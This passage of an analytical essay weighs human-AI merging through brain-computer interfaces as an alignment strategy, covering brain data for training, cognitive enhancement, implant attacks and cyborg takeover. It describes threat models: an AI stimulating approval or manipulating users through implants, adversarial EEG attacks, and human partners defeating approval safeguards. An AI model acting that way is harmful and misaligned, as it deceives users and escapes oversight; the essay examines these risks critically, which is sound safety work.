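Musk replies that the AI would feel like part of you. Tim Urban, explaining this idea, expected a disagreement with the AI to feel like an internal debate. That would remove a useful defence. A customer who knows an argument comes from a salesman can allow for the salesman's motives, but someone who mistakes an AI's argument for their own thought has no reason to consider the AI's motives.

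Perhaps closeness would still make alignment somewhat more likely, for instance by helping the AI to learn what its user wants. We can work out how much it would need to help. Give a future with an aligned AI a value of 1 and one with an unaligned AI a value of 0. If access to people's brains makes an unaligned AI more harmful, its value after merging falls to −h. Let p be the probability of alignment without merging and q the probability with it. Merging is then the safer choice only if

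q > (p + h) / (1 + h)

Suppose p is 80 per cent. If h is 0.5, merging has to raise the probability of alignment to at least 87 per cent to be worthwhile. If h is 0.05, 81 per cent is enough.

An AI powerful enough to defeat humanity anyway would gain little from a few implants, so merging would add little danger, and even a slight improvement in alignment would justify it. Merging might add much more danger if people could otherwise contain the AI. The objection to merging is therefore strongest for systems that still need human help to do serious damage. In every case, supporters have to show that merging makes the AI more likely to be aligned, and so far they have offered mainly analogies.

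### Brain data as a training signal

A more modest proposal is to record people's brain activity and use it to train AI. Saturnin Pugnet's manifesto lists this as one of three ways BCIs could help with alignment, along with using the brain as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence and increasing the bandwidth between mind and machine. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues also consider training AI on brain data, as well as other ideas from neuroscience, such as imitating the brain's architecture and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI.

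Supporters hope that brain activity contains information about people's values that they don't express in words. Someone rating a joke usually gives it a single score, but a brain recording might show that they found it funny, slightly disgusting and a little dull. Researchers would still have to discover which signals correspond to which reactions, probably by asking people. niplav also doubts that the brain stores a person's ultimate values separately from their habits and plans, in a form an AI could copy.

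Harada and Oseki tested a simple version of the idea. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG recordings from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews. A language model had to pick the more positive of two sentences:

| Information given to the model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

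Using the EEG removed about a sixth of the model's errors, so it did contain useful information. Harada and Oseki then used the model's choices to train an older, smaller language model to write positive reviews. That language model did about as well as one trained on people's explicit ratings.

The experiment shows little about learning human values, because whether a review is positive is a fact about the review. The readers were trying to work out the reviewer's opinion, and nobody asked them which sentences they preferred. Also, most of the accuracy came from the text, and the researchers needed labelled examples to train the model.

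Another experiment, by researchers at Microsoft and the South Korean university KAIST, is closer to what merger would require. They recorded people's EEG as they watched an AI perform tasks. The signals differed depending on whether the AI had misunderstood the person's goal or had chosen an unexpected way of reaching the right one. In simulations where the person's goal suddenly changed, an AI that used both signals adapted faster than one that used a single signal or relied on behaviour alone.

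If someone wanted a glass but their robotic arm was reaching for a cup, this could let the arm change course before they had worked out how to object. But the researchers tested the AI's adaptation only in simulation, where they knew the person's goal. A real system would also have to distinguish surprise from disapproval, since an unexpected route may be better than the one the person had in mind.

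Brain data can't reveal an objection to a mistake the person hasn't noticed, so it has the same weakness as ordinary feedback when an AI's work is too complex to check. An AI trained to produce signs of approval might also learn to please people in ways they would reject on reflection. With a two-way implant, it could stimulate the approval directly. And an AI can know exactly what someone wants without trying to provide it, and could use that knowledge to manipulate them, as a con artist does.

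Better evidence would come from cases where people's brain data conflicted with their stated choices. Researchers could train one AI on each, give the participants time to think, and see which AI's decisions they endorsed. The researchers would also need to compare using brain data with spending the same money on more written feedback.

If brain data passed such tests, a limited number of volunteers wearing headsets might be able to supply it. Nobody would need a two-way implant, and the AI wouldn't have to stay connected to anyone. Even a complete success would therefore support collecting brain data rather than merging.

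### Making people more intelligent without attaching an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have both argued for making people more intelligent so that they can solve problems like alignment. This would augment people without merging them with AI. If it worked, premise 5 would be unnecessary, because there would be no AI part to trust.

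McCoy wants something similar before AI systems start improving themselves without limit: "We should make ourselves smarter using neurotech first". In the meantime, McCoy would slow the development of the most advanced AI and use current models to help. The longer-term aim is for people and AI to "grow together", so the plan might lead to a merger, though it needn't start with one.

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the stronger claim that superhuman minds that work like human brains would avoid the alignment problem "entirely" if they came before human-level AI. It describes several ways to create such minds, including implants, genetic engineering and digital copies of brains. The claim is too optimistic. An enhanced person would start with human motives, which is a real advantage over an AI with unknown ones, but people with human motives have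 started wars and run dictatorships.

Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent. niplav lists some possibilities, such as looking up facts instantly, sending a complicated idea straight to another person's brain, or holding about 11 items in mind at once instead of 7, but no existing implant does any of these.

Time is an equally serious problem. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that participants expected the more complex technologies to affect alignment more but take longer to develop. Neurotechnology hardware in general might arrive after human-level AI. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* thought the same was probably true of genetic engineering, at least if it meant altering embryos, who would have to grow up before they could help.

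Augmentation would also help the people building AI work faster. If ten researchers worked on making AI more capable for every one who worked on alignment, and an implant doubled everyone's output, the ratio would still be ten to one, but dangerous AI would arrive sooner. niplav points out that AI researchers are already very intelligent. If their work is as dangerous as critics believe, intelligence hasn't stopped them from doing it, so people may need more wisdom rather than more intelligence.

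Implants that make researchers cleverer could still favour safety in two ways. They would help alignment more than capability if alignment depends more on insight and capability more on computing power. The inventors of an effective implant could also offer it only to people working on safety, which niplav thinks might make a decisive difference, though someone would then have to choose who received it.

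The proposal needs a safe method that makes healthy adults measurably better at solving new problems, and enough time to use it. It now has neither, although a long pause in AI development could provide the time.

### Attacks on implants and the power of their makers

Even a perfectly aligned AI could harm its user if somebody else controlled the connection between them. An attacker who altered the signals leaving the brain could make the AI carry out the attacker's wishes as if they were the user's.

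This concern is realistic because BCIs run ordinary software with ordinary flaws. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) says that BCIs have "an enormous and unguarded attack surface", meaning many places where an intruder could try to get in. Madhavapeddy and colleagues found more than 300 vulnerabilities in BCI software in 2022, and in September 2026 they published a new study of attacks on BCIs that use AI.

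Attackers can also target the decoder, because small, deliberate changes to an EEG signal can cause it to misread the signal. Many defences developed for image recognition make EEG decoders less accurate with normal signals, although newer methods may avoid this.

An attack on a device that only reads brain activity could expose private information or send false commands. An attack on a two-way implant could also affect what the user feels or wants, and the user might not notice. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that within a decade AI systems will both read from and write to patients' brains, for example to adjust neural activity in people whose disorders don't respond to other treatment. Patients may have good reasons to accept the risk, but if billions of healthy people used the same few products, a single flaw could affect a large part of humanity at once.

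The manufacturer can control the implant without breaking in, because its engineers decide where the implant reads and stimulates, which AI it connects to and what that AI learns from the data. They may want what is good for users, but a new owner, a court or a government could later force them to change the product. niplav mentions an earlier essay on BCIs as a possible aid to permanent totalitarian rule. A state that could detect or suppress disloyal thoughts would be much harder to overthrow.

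Users may also find it hard to switch away from an implant. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can change to another the same day, but changing an implant may mean another operation. Tu notes that studies of implants have reported problems including the loss of functions that people may depend on. A person who can speak only through a device has little bargaining power if its maker raises the price or changes the terms.

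Some of these problems are fixable. Designers could make implants read-only unless a patient needs stimulation, keep the decoder on a device the user owns, and include a physical switch that works without the manufacturer's servers. Lawmakers could require companies to support implants for as long as people have them. But these measures would mainly protect the user from other people, and wouldn't make an unaligned AI safe to connect.

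### When the merged person is the danger

Premise 5 is also only about whether the AI would work against the person it had joined. It offers no protection to anyone else.

In *Cyborg Takeover*, Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue that people working closely with AI will probably become dangerous before AI alone does. They use "cyborgs" to mean humans and AI systems whose thinking is highly integrated, which doesn't require an implant. They worry that cyborgs could seize power, and that safety measures designed for AI alone would be insufficient. They label the essay "paranoid speculation".

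Soundar and alkjash open with an example from 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. They were surprised, because they had expected OpenAI to prove it first. OpenAI had a professional mathematics team and models with a stronger record in mathematical research, while Anthropic's effort seemed to consist of Alpöge working with Claude in his spare time.

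This case is weak evidence for the general claim. Proving a theorem is very different from taking over a country, and the case doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed or whether Claude could have found the proof alone or with a different partner.

The thesis is more plausible for tasks where people still have something the AI lacks. *Cyborg Periods* defines a cyborg period as the time when human-AI teams outperform both people and AI working alone. Chess had such a period before people became a hindrance to the programs. Other fields might pass through it quickly or skip it. A person trying to gain power could contribute a legal identity, access to buildings and the trust of colleagues, which may remain useful after the AI becomes the better strategist.

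A human partner can also defeat safeguards that depend on human approval. If an AI must get a person's approval before taking a risky action, the rule protects the public only when that person wants to prevent harm. Even a company that tests its model before release can't check the intentions of everyone who will use it.

Soundar and alkjash add that a pause in AI research might not remove the danger, since more people would adopt existing AI and the interfaces would keep improving. This complicates McCoy's plan to use a slowdown to enhance people with the help of current AI, because a pause would give everyone time to become more capable, not only well-meaning people.

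Musk's plan for billions of human-AI partners partly addresses this, because no single partner could easily dominate the rest. It would work only if people got comparable implants at about the same time. The first users are patients, but the first healthy users would probably be people who get access through their money or their employer. programjames expects the staff of leading AI companies to be early users of brain-reading headsets. niplav thinks an attempt to create superintelligent people would most likely enhance only a small group, who might be unable to cope with what they learned or become "drunk with power".

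After such a merger, a few thousand customers, employees or officials could therefore be in control, together with whoever supplied their implants. Everyone else would depend on the goodwill of minds more capable than their own, the situation merging was supposed to prevent.
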